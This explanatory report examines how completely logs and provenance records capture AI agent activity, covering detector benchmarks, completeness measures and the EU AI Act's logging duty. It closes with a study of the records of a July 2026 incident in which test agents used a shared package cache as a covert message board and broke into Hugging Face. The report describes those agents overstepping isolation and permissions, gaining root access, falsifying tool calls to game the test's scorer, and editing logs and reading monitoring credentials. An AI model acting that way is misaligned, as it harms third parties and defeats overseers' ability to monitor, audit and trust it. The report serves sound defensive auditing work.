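Some agents have permission to communicate only about certain subjects. Suppose agent A sends agent B a daily progress report. A complete record contains the report's sender, recipient and full text. If the wording has a second meaning that only the two agents know, the record does not include that meaning.

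An argument by Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, helps to explain why better event capture would not solve this. They study attackers who get an agent to corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings, using permissions that the agent legitimately has. Let π(x) be everything a detector receives about an operation x. If a harmful operation *a* and a legitimate operation *b* look the same to the detector, it has to treat them the same way:

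```
if π(a) = π(b), then decision(a) = decision(b)
```

A detector that receives only the writer, the file and the kind of operation cannot distinguish a report with a hidden message from one without it. A detector that also reads the text still needs some way to tell that the wording carries a second meaning.

A more reliable defence is to limit how much a message can carry. Lampson suggested restricting the format of the service's bill, which could reduce a leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An operator could similarly replace an agent's written report with a status field that has four permitted values. The contents of each report could then carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 100 reports could carry at most 200 bits. The timing of reports could still carry information unless the operator fixed the schedule. Agents would also no longer be able to explain unexpected problems, which may be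 the main reason for having reports.

The graph can still help after the event. If B opens a file whose name appears in A's transcript but in none of B's recorded inputs, the investigator has a reason to look for a channel between them. This would not prove that a channel exists, because B might have guessed the name or learned it from an unrecorded input.

### Anomaly detection on provenance graphs

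The shared-object query finds only the pattern it specifies. Anomaly detectors instead learn what normal activity looks like in a provenance graph and flag whatever departs from it. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a simple one called Velox:

1. For each edge, Velox takes the text that describes the two nodes, such as a program's command line and a file's path.
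2. It converts the text into lists of numbers, in which similar descriptions have similar values.
3. A small neural network, trained on harmless activity, predicts which type of system call connects the two nodes.
4. The edge gets a high score if the network considered the actual system call unlikely.
5. Velox flags the nodes on any edge whose score exceeds a threshold, which it sets using separate data.

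A common scoring rule is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the call that occurred. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to a Python process reading a cached library and 0.01 to the same process changing a system settings file. The scores are about 0.05 and 4.6. With a threshold of 3, only the second event would raise an alarm.

Judging by the same numbers, this method may miss a storage channel because agents read from the package cache all the time. A read would get a low score even if the file contained a message. But an agent that wrote an unusual but harmless program could easily set off an alarm.

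### What the re-evaluations found

Developers of these detectors have often reported nearly perfect results. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, tested those claims by rebuilding eight leading detectors in a common framework. Bilot and Pasquier's account of this and a related study lists nine shortcomings. Some systems had learned from the test data. Results also varied widely between runs of the same system with the same settings. Developers had often tuned their own system carefully and left its competitors untuned.

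Labelling was another serious problem. Some evaluations counted every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, so a detector got credit for flagging harmless files and programs nearby. In datasets where earlier work had labelled thousands of nodes as malicious, a manual check found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes. A detector could seem accurate while giving an investigator thousands of irrelevant items to read.

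Velox matched much more complex systems while using less time and memory. This led Bilot and Pasquier to question the datasets too. Most come from exercises run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. In those exercises, the harmless background activity was partly artificial and the attacks were unusually conspicuous.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) later compared four learned detectors, including Velox, with an even simpler method: flagging any process not on a list of the program names and paths that appeared during training. On all four main datasets, the list had the best scores on two measures that balance missed attacks against false alarms, at thresholds set in advance.

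The result shows that high scores on these datasets are weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about cause and effect. It does not make the list a good defence. Guerra and colleagues warn that an attacker can evade the list by using programs already on the machine, and an agent's side channel might well consist of a familiar program reading and writing files.

One of their learned detectors, Theseus, improved on the list on one dataset, Theia, when the researchers lowered the detector's threshold. Theia's records had far fewer missing command lines and other details than those of the other three datasets. This suggests that complex detectors may have shown so little advantage partly because they were working from incomplete records.

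### Why a small false-alarm rate is still too high

Harmful events are usually so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a machine records one million events, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 99% of harmful events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

```
true alarms   = 0.99  × 10       ≈ 10
false alarms  = 0.001 × 999,990  ≈ 1,000
share true    = 10 / 1,010       ≈ 1%
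```

An investigator would have to check about 100 alarms for each real one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

The same effect appears in Guerra and colleagues' results for the list of known programs:

| Dataset | Harmless processes wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that were real |
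|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.12% | 42.9% |
| FiveDirections | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| Trace | 0.03% | 5.7% |
| Theia | 0.24% | 17.7% |

The false-alarm rates for Cadets and FiveDirections are almost the same, but an alarm was far more likely to be real in Cadets. The published figures imply that attack processes were much rarer in FiveDirections. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use for estimating an investigator's workload unless the number of harmful events is also known, and nobody knows that number for side channels between agents.

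An operator can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. If ten harmful events belong to the same attack, finding one may be enough to start an investigation. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, tested detectors that make this trade-off differently, using a Windows test environment with 44 malicious nodes and 23,573 harmless ones. Kairos found 42 of the malicious nodes but raised 2,821 false alarms. Orthrus found only one, with about three false alarms. An investigator would probably prefer Orthrus for noticing this attack, but would need other methods to work out what the attacker had done. Accepting more misses is riskier when a side channel leaves only one or two recorded events.

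Detectors raise more false alarms when harmless activity changes often. Xiao and colleagues also tested five detectors on data from users of a technology company's security services, and three had false-alarm rates above 23% under these conditions, even with no attack under way. The researchers' remedy lowered the rate from about 25% to about 10%, which would still mean 100,000 false alarms per million harmless events.

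They traced much of the problem to unfamiliar behaviour. In one of the DARPA datasets, over 96% of processes had logs in which less than a fifth of the entries were unfamiliar. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and about 20% had only unfamiliar entries. An agent that writes and runs new programs for each task could easily be even harder to model.

### Tests on AI agents

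Very few researchers have tested these detectors on AI agents. King and colleagues report that no standard dataset for detecting intrusions on a machine contains sessions by language-model agents. The detectors may therefore perform better or worse on agents than results from those datasets suggest.

The test by Chen and colleagues is one of the few exceptions. It covered four kinds of agent work, including coding and general assistance. The detectors included UNICORN, which learns from provenance graphs, and others that used file changes, fixed rules or sequences of system calls. The team trained them on 176 harmless runs, then tested them on 60 other harmless runs and 55 attacks on an agent's memory, instructions or settings. In 32 of the 60 harmless runs, the agent legitimately changed its own stored state. Without such runs, a detector that flagged every change would have seemed very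 accurate.

The broader detectors flagged a substantial part of the agents' legitimate activity, and the more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. Training a separate model for each kind of work helped only modestly. The detectors made these errors because they lacked the context to tell a harmful change from a legitimate one. Poor recording was not the cause, since the recorder captured all 16 combinations of operation and file type in a separate check.

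These attacks involved an agent's own files, so the test does not measure how well a detector finds communication between agents. The two-agent attack on AEGIS comes closer, but a single staged attack cannot give a detection rate. A more informative test would run many agents on ordinary work with shared caches, add a known number of exchanges between agents that should be isolated, and count missed exchanges and false alarms.

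## Measuring how complete a record is

A tester who plants 50 exchanges between agents can count how many a detector misses. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of what the agents did, so it is much harder to tell how much a record is missing.

A record's completeness is the number of actions it contains divided by the number that occurred, including those nobody recorded. The first number is easy to get by counting the actions in the record. A log of 900 actions is 90% complete if the agent took 1,000 actions and 9% complete if it took 10,000, and the log could be identical in both cases.

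### Coverage, fidelity and phases

In the appendix to *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues give formulas for several measures of a record. An operator first decides which kinds of action are relevant. For each relevant action, the operator also lists the fields that an auditor would need to reconstruct its outside effect. Two of the measures are then:

```
                        relevant actions with at least one recorded field
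action coverage rate =  -------------------------------------------------
                        relevant actions that occurred

record fidelity      =  average of (needed fields recorded / needed fields),
                        over the relevant actions that the record covers
```

The following example applies both measures to the `build.py` run. It assumes that all eight events are relevant, that the script prints nothing, and that a record covers only the events it contains directly. The lists of needed fields are invented.

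| Event | Needed fields | Default spans | Full transcript | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent calls the shell tool | Tool, command, result, time | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | None |
| 2. Python process starts | Program, arguments, user, time | None | None | 4 of 4 |
| 3. Library reads credentials | Process, file, time | None | None | 3 of 3 |
| 4. Script writes `summary.csv` | Process, file, contents, time | None | None | 3 of 4 |
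| 5. Script sends a request | Process, address, contents, time | None | None | 3 of 4 |
| 6. Service changes a record | Customer, old value, new value, time | None | None | None |
| 7. Scheduled job reads the file | Process, file, time | None | None | 3 of 3 |
| 8. Agent reports that it is done | Text, time | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| **Action coverage rate** | | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| **Record fidelity** | | 50% | 100% | 90% |

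Fidelity and coverage are each misleading without the other. The transcript has perfect fidelity even though it lacks six of the eight events, because fidelity is averaged only over the events that a record covers. An operator could exploit this by deleting events 4 and 5 from the kernel record, which would raise its fidelity to 100% but lower its coverage to 37.5%.

Coverage also depends on how lenient the auditor is, because an action counts as covered if even one of its fields is recorded. The kernel record contains encrypted traffic from around the time of events 1 and 8. If the auditor accepts that traffic as a record of when the events happened, the kernel record's coverage rises to 87.5% and its fidelity falls to 75%. Combining the kernel record with the transcript also gives 87.5% coverage, but with 93% fidelity.

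Another measure applies to the phases of a run, where a phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same kind:

```
lifecycle phase coverage = phases identifiable from the record / phases that occurred
```

In the earlier example of an email that a policy check stopped, the phases might be drafting, refusal, rewriting, approval and sending. A record that contains only the final email covers one of the five, or 20%. A missing phase could contain one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also propose reporting the total length of the missing phases. They suggest that software may have to mark each phase's start and end to distinguish unrecorded phases from those that never happened.

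The `build.py` scores can be calculated only because the run is invented and its eight events are known. Nian and colleagues have not calculated their measures for a deployed agent. They say a full demonstration would need a deployment in which somebody already knows the true violations, and they don't say what score is good enough. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. Nobody seems to have published a coverage rate for any deployed agent.

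### Rules that a record cannot settle

A record can score well on all of these measures and still not contain what an auditor needs. The proof by Nian and colleagues that a missing field can make a rule undecidable rests on their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if

```
needed fields ⊆ fields recorded across all the steps that bear on the rule
```

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If one needed field is absent from every relevant entry, the condition fails.

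Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it is useful because a developer can compare the rules with the log format before an agent runs. If three of ten rules need an approval field that the format lacks, and the other seven can be checked, 70% of the rules are decidable.

The definition is sometimes stricter than an auditor needs. Under it, a log without file names can never show whether an agent broke the earlier rule against contacting an outside service after reading a credentials file. But if the log is missing no events and contains no outside contact, the agent cannot have broken the rule.

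A missing event can be worse than a missing field because it can give the auditor a false answer rather than no answer. Suppose the log includes file names, but the recorder dropped the read of the credentials file during a burst of activity. The other entries contain every field the rule needs, so the rule counts as decidable, and the agent wrongly passes the check. Auditors therefore need to know how likely it is that events are missing before they trust a passing result.

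### Planting known events

The most direct way to know how many events occurred is to generate them oneself, as Houssel and colleagues did with workloads of 50,000 events. They point out that earlier surveys of provenance systems largely assumed recorders capture events faithfully and completely.

Planted events give an exact loss rate, even under heavy load, but only for events of the same kind. A recorder that records the creation of 50,000 files may still miss every read of a memory-mapped file. If testers plant a mixture of events, the completeness rate depends on the proportions they choose. For a recorder that captures ordinary reads but not mapped ones, a test with 900 ordinary and 100 mapped reads gives 90% completeness, and reversing the proportions gives 10%. To choose a realistic mixture, testers would need to know what agents do, which requires a complete record of their work.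 It is better to report a separate rate for each kind of event.

An operator could also plant events during real sessions. For example, a small program in the agent's container could read a specially named file at random times, and the operator could count how many of those reads appear in the record. This would measure loss under the agent's actual workload, but only for that kind of read.

### Testing one system call at a time

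*ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that automatically tests which kinds of events a recorder can capture. It helps to know this before measuring how many events the recorder loses.

ProvMark tests how a recorder represents `close`, the system call a program makes when it finishes using a file, by building two almost identical programs. Both open a file, but only one closes it. ProvMark runs each program several times with the recorder on and removes details that change between runs, such as times. It then matches the recorder's graph of the program that doesn't call `close` to part of the graph of the one that does. The unmatched part is how the recorder represents `close`. If everything matches, the recorder probably didn't record the call.

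Chan and colleagues tested 44 system calls on three recorders with close to default settings:

| Recorder | Where it captures events | Calls recorded | Calls ProvMark could not test | Examples of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Linux audit system | 30 | 2 | Changes of file owner, creation of pipes |
| OPUS | C library functions | 31 | 2 | File reads and writes |
| CamFlow | Kernel security hooks | 32 | 3 | Symbolic links, creation of pipes |

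The totals are almost equal, but the recorders miss very different calls. Only 20 of the calls were captured by all three. OPUS would record that the Python process opened the credentials file and `summary.csv`, but not that it read the first and wrote the second. That gap matters much more to an investigator than a missing symbolic link, yet each call counts equally in the total.

A record can include a system call but omit how the processes involved are related. SPADE recorded `vfork`, which starts a new process, but did not connect the new process to its parent. Linux's audit system reports a call when it finishes, and `vfork` makes the parent wait for the child, so SPADE received the child's actions before the event that identified its parent. Anyone using that graph to trace an agent's activity would be unable to follow it from the parent process to the child.

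Chan and colleagues also consider a failed call, in which an ordinary user tries to overwrite the machine's list of accounts by renaming another file. Only OPUS recorded the attempt.

These results are mainly of historical interest because they apply to versions from 2019 or earlier. The method handles only activity that happens the same way every time, which excludes most concurrent and network activity, and the 44 calls are a small part of the more than 300 that Linux had then. It also tests whether a recorder can capture a call, not whether it keeps up under load. CamFlow recorded file creation in ProvMark's test but lost about 95% of new files in the burst test by Houssel and colleagues.

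### Estimating what two records both missed

Epidemiologists also have to estimate the number of unrecorded events, such as unregistered deaths. One method, capture-recapture, does this using the overlap between two lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applies it to official and church records of deaths.

Suppose two records of an agent's commands contain 80 and 60 commands, and 48 commands are in both. The first record contains 48 of the 60 commands in the second, or 80%. If the records are independent, the first should also contain about 80% of all the commands. Since it has 80, there should be about 100 in total. The two records together contain 92 different commands, so about eight are in neither. The formula gives the same answer:

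```
in neither = (only in the first × only in the second) / in both
           = (32 × 12) / 48
           = 8
```

Independence here means that being in one record makes a command no more or less likely to be in the other. If both records tend to miss the same commands, the estimate is too low. Imagine 200 commands, half of them easy to record and half hard, perhaps because they finish within milliseconds. Each record has a 90% chance of containing an easy command and a 10% chance of containing a hard one:

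| Commands | Number | In each record | In both | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to record | 100 | 90 | 81 | 1 |
| Hard to record | 100 | 10 | 1 | 81 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 82 | 82 |

Each record has 18 commands that the other lacks, so the formula gives 18 × 18 / 82, or about four missing commands, when 82 are actually missing. The formula underestimates when the same commands are hard for both recorders to capture, even if the recorders don't affect each other. Actions that neither can ever record, such as event 6, don't affect the estimate.

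Epidemiologists also have to compare sources that aren't independent. In *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reporting in Belgium, the microbiologists behind one list were also legally required to report cases to the other. The study warns that this probably made reporting seem more complete than it was. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. The Bohol study found that two official sources depended heavily on each other, so it combined them before comparing them with the church records. An agent's spans and transcript should probably also count as one record, since the harness produces both.

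The estimate can also be too high. If an investigator recognises only 40 of the 48 shared commands, the formula gives 20 missing commands instead of eight. ExecWeave's matching rule could cause this error, because it leaves ambiguous tool calls unlinked. The formula divides by zero when two records have no events in common, as with the transcript and kernel record of the `build.py` run. The method works only for a kind of action that both records can contain, such as starting a program through the shell tool.

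A high estimate of how much is missing is therefore a good reason to look for faults in the recorders or the matching, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the record is nearly complete.

### Checking a random sample

When a record is too large to check in full, an investigator can check a random sample. Suppose they pick 100 file writes from the kernel record and find that the application trace accounts for every one. The trace could still be missing some of the others. If it were missing 3% of them, the chance of finding no misses in 100 checks would be

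```
0.97^100 ≈ 0.048
```

or just under 5%. A higher miss rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the 95% upper limit is about 3%. In general, no misses in *n* checks gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a miss, while two misses in 100 checks would raise it to about 6%.

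Because the sample came from the kernel record, the limit does not cover writes that the kernel recorder also missed. It also depends on careful checking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Similarly, an investigator who treats any mention of a file as an explanation for every write to it will find few misses.

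Even with a low miss rate, an important action can go unrecorded. At a 3% miss rate, 300 of 10,000 writes would be missing from the trace. If only one of the 10,000 was harmful, a random sample of 100 would have a 1% chance of including it. It makes more sense to check every action of the most dangerous kinds, such as changes to login settings, and sample the rest.

### What a completeness claim should state

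"The log is complete" is too vague to test. A useful claim says which kinds of action it covers, at which layers, over what period, with what measured loss, and how the record is protected. An invented example might be:

| Item | Claim |
|---|---|
| Kinds of action | Programs started and files opened by the agent's processes and their descendants |
| Layers | The Linux kernel on one machine, with no records from remote services |
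| Period | 1 to 30 November 2026, except for 40 minutes during a restart on 12 November |
| Loss | None of 50,000 planted events of each kind, at the highest rate seen in real use |
| Integrity | Numbered and signed entries, stored on a server that the agent cannot write to |

With this information, an auditor can decide what a gap in the record means. If the record doesn't show the agent's processes starting a program, that is fairly good evidence that they didn't start it before or after the restart. If the record doesn't show a network connection, that is no evidence that none was made, because the claim doesn't cover connections.

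Nian and colleagues propose a similar disclosure, called an Auditability Card. Its six questions are about which actions are recorded, which phases are covered, which rules an auditor can check, who is responsible for each action, how the logs are protected against tampering, and what happens if logs are missing. The card covers which actions a system records, but not what share of them. Their sample card for the Aegis gateway lists tool calls with full arguments and outputs, but gives no coverage rate. A developer could therefore answer all six questions honestly without disclosing that the recorder loses half its events.

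### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

European law will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but it sets no minimum completeness rate. The AI Act's article on record-keeping, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and helping organisations monitor the operation of the systems they use.

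The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could disagree with a provider who argues that application-level logs are enough.

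The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether an agent is covered depends on its intended use, so one that only builds reports with scripts like `build.py` would probably not be covered.

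Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft that Europe's standards bodies circulated for comment in May, covers how to choose which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for the Act, on quality management.

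Better system logs may not be enough either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems share high-risk work, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A complete log of inputs, outputs and tool calls could still not show whether the person responsible for checking the agent's work had done so.

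## What the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident captured

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators had to work out what over a thousand agents had done from records not designed for that purpose. They also estimated how much was missing from those records, which researchers have rarely done for agents outside a planned experiment.

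### The incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret value. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other, but they could all install software through Artifactory, a shared package repository that keeps copies of packages in a cache. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by putting its request in the name of a new folder in the cache. Other agents found the folder and replied in the same way, so the cache became a storage channel.

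*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this message board by the end of 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

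### The four records

| Record | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 agent transcripts | Reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs | Times of individual actions, and some stretches of activity |
| A dump of the cache, made on 20 July | Messages, fragments of files and the time of each entry | Proof of who wrote a message, and any sign of who read it |
| OpenAI's service logs and security alerts | Requests to the package repository and other services, often timed to the minute | The agents' reasons |
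| Hugging Face's logs | The attackers' actions on its systems | The agents' reasons, and what they did elsewhere |

The dump contained about 20 million files and folders. By convention, agents began their messages with "zz", and about 1.2 million entries had this prefix. Most of these were file fragments, because an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to send it. The investigators identified 5,855 files and about 63,000 ordinary messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also checked the entries without the prefix and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

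The same event could look different in different records. OpenAI's list of events gives 16:01 on 8 July as the time of the first message-board entry after a rebuild of the repository. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00, and report that its author had spent about seven hours creating test folders. The 16:01 entry was therefore probably a test. A log can show that an agent created a folder, but the transcript was needed to show that the agent was not yet trying to contact anyone.

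The two accounts agree to within minutes on when the main steps of the attack happened. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI gives the time as 09:41. This agreement is weaker confirmation than independent accounts would give, because Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details.

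Connecting Hugging Face's records to OpenAI's took longer. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package repository. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

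According to Hugging Face, the agents took 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the company's warning that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report matching the 17,600 actions to individual transcripts, which would show much more clearly how much of the attack the transcripts contain.

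### Tracing messages to their authors

Agents signed messages with names they had chosen, and the cache did not verify who wrote them, so any agent could use any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Nineteen agents published keys for cryptographic signatures that day, but they signed only 429 messages before it ended. In Wang and colleagues' scheme for provenance links, an unsigned name on a message is a declared link, the least reliable kind.

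Wijk and colleagues got better evidence of who wrote each message by looking for the tool call that created it. Searching the transcripts for the message's text is not enough, because every agent that listed the folder received the same text as tool output. The writer's transcript should also have the text in a tool call, unless the agent ran a script that composed the message.

Tracing also let the investigators find out how many transcripts they lacked. In early August, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the authors of six of the 15.

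OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced a quarter of those to the 285 transcripts. After allowing for some authors that the search had missed, it estimated that these transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators needed the cache as a second list to make this estimate, because a missing transcript leaves no gap in the others that closer reading could reveal.

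OpenAI next provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It found these with a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The investigators used the new set to correct some misunderstandings. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name.

They repeated the tracing test on the combined set with a new random sample of 100 messages, leaving out file fragments. An AI agent searched every transcript for each message's author:

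| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent and the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| The likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| The agent, but a container reset had erased the activity | 2 |
| The likely agent, but no tool call, for no known reason | 1 |
| An agent whose script probably sent the message, but not the moment it did so | 1 |
| No agent | 1 |

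These rows add up to 101. The four middle rows add up to seven messages, but the investigators count six in their text, so one message probably appears twice. A message sent by a background program would fit two of the rows.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The sample had only 100 messages, so by itself it is compatible with true figures as low as about 95% and 87%. The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also supports the higher figures, because the transcript of any agent that used the board would normally include the board's location.

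These completeness rates cover one kind of action, posting an ordinary message on the main board. They are good evidence that few of the board's users are missing from the dataset, but weaker evidence about the commands agents ran against Hugging Face, which the investigators did not sample.

### Where activity went missing

Container resets caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages there that it had written but did not remember sending. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. OpenAI redacted part of the method, so outsiders can't fully check that figure.

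Other transcripts seem to stop early. Three of the sampled messages appeared about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that posted them had ended. The latest came from a background program that posted a message whenever a common file-archiving tool ran. That agent's transcript contained the tool call that had started the program many hours earlier, but not the message. The agent may have kept working after its transcript ended, or it may have stopped while its container kept running.

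The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the current time, such as by running the `date` command. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 120. The method would put step 105 a quarter of the way between them, at 10:02:30. But if step 104 was a build that took six minutes, step 105 would actually have happened after 10:06.

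In about 139,000 tests of the method, the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the method is probably less accurate over long stretches without one. It can establish which day a group of agents joined the attack, but not always which of two agents acted first.

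This gap was in the dataset, not necessarily in what OpenAI had captured. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check, but said it lacked the time and computing power to do so for all of them.

The dump also had gaps. OpenAI estimates that it contains at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through the package repository, but some agents also shared files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for such channels and concluded that these channels probably carried a small minority of the communication. Their search was not exhaustive, and they found one channel only when they looked for deleted messages.

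### False entries and attempts to alter records

Wijk and colleagues found tool calls that agents had falsified in about 7% of the transcripts. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases that they knew about from other evidence. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the test's scorer, not human readers. But the investigators caution that a sufficiently successful falsification might not be visible in a transcript at all.

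OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This seems to conflict with what Wijk and colleagues found, which was false output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The graders and monitors may have used a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

Many agents also edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent successfully changed an earlier entry in a transcript. This is some evidence for keeping records outside an agent's reach.

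The cache was less secure because agents needed write access to it to send messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. But agents gained administrator access to the repository on 13 July, a week before OpenAI made the dump, and had taken over more of the surrounding system by 19 July. The investigators think significant changes to the dump are unlikely but cannot rule them out.

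### Limits on the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's infrastructure and the question of whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could request data, but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. OpenAI said that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

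OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. The investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

Wijk and colleagues needed AI models because there was far too much text for three people to read. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they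 are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

These problems matter more for findings that no agent did something, such as successfully deleting a message, than for findings that one did. To show that no agent did something, the analysis agents must have missed nothing in more than a thousand very long transcripts. Once they have found the tool call that wrote a message, a person can check it fairly easily.

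### What system-level capture might have added

A recorder that the agents could not access might have filled several of these gaps. This is an inference, because neither report describes a kernel-level record of each agent's processes.

| Gap | What a system-level recorder might have added | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Activity erased by resets | Programs, files and connections, if the recorder stored its entries elsewhere | The agent's reasoning |
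| Transcripts that end early | Later activity in the container, such as the background program's requests | Any later reasoning |
| No times for individual actions | The time when each process started | A certain match between each process and its tool call |
| Falsified tool calls | The programs that actually ran | Protection against an agent with full control of the machine |
| Messages on other platforms | The address, the time and the amount of data | The text, if the agent encrypted it |
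| Actions inside Hugging Face | Outgoing traffic only | The effects, which had to come from Hugging Face's own records |

OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained root access to the virtual machine in which its container ran. From then on, it could have interfered with a recorder there. A recorder on the host, the computer that runs the virtual machine, would have been safer but would have captured less. The agent's programs make their system calls to the virtual machine's own kernel, so the host mainly handles the virtual machine's network traffic and disk reads and writes. A reasonable compromise would be to record inside the virtual machine and send the entries straight to a separate server, as WinSeal does.

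The agents might have been able to interfere with even a recorder on a host machine. On 19 July, agents gained root access to one of the machines that ran OpenAI's containers. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring. It has since begun adding more sensors on its host machines.

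The message board was on a separate server, so a shared-object query on kernel records from the agents' machines would probably not have found it. An investigator would have needed the repository's own log, and even that might not have distinguished one agent from another, because many agents shared a single login to the repository until early July.

The amount of data would have been manageable. In one test of eAudit, each event took up an average of 17 bytes. At that size, recording 20,000 agents that each produced 100 events a second would have taken about three terabytes a day. Finding the important events and acting on them would have been harder.

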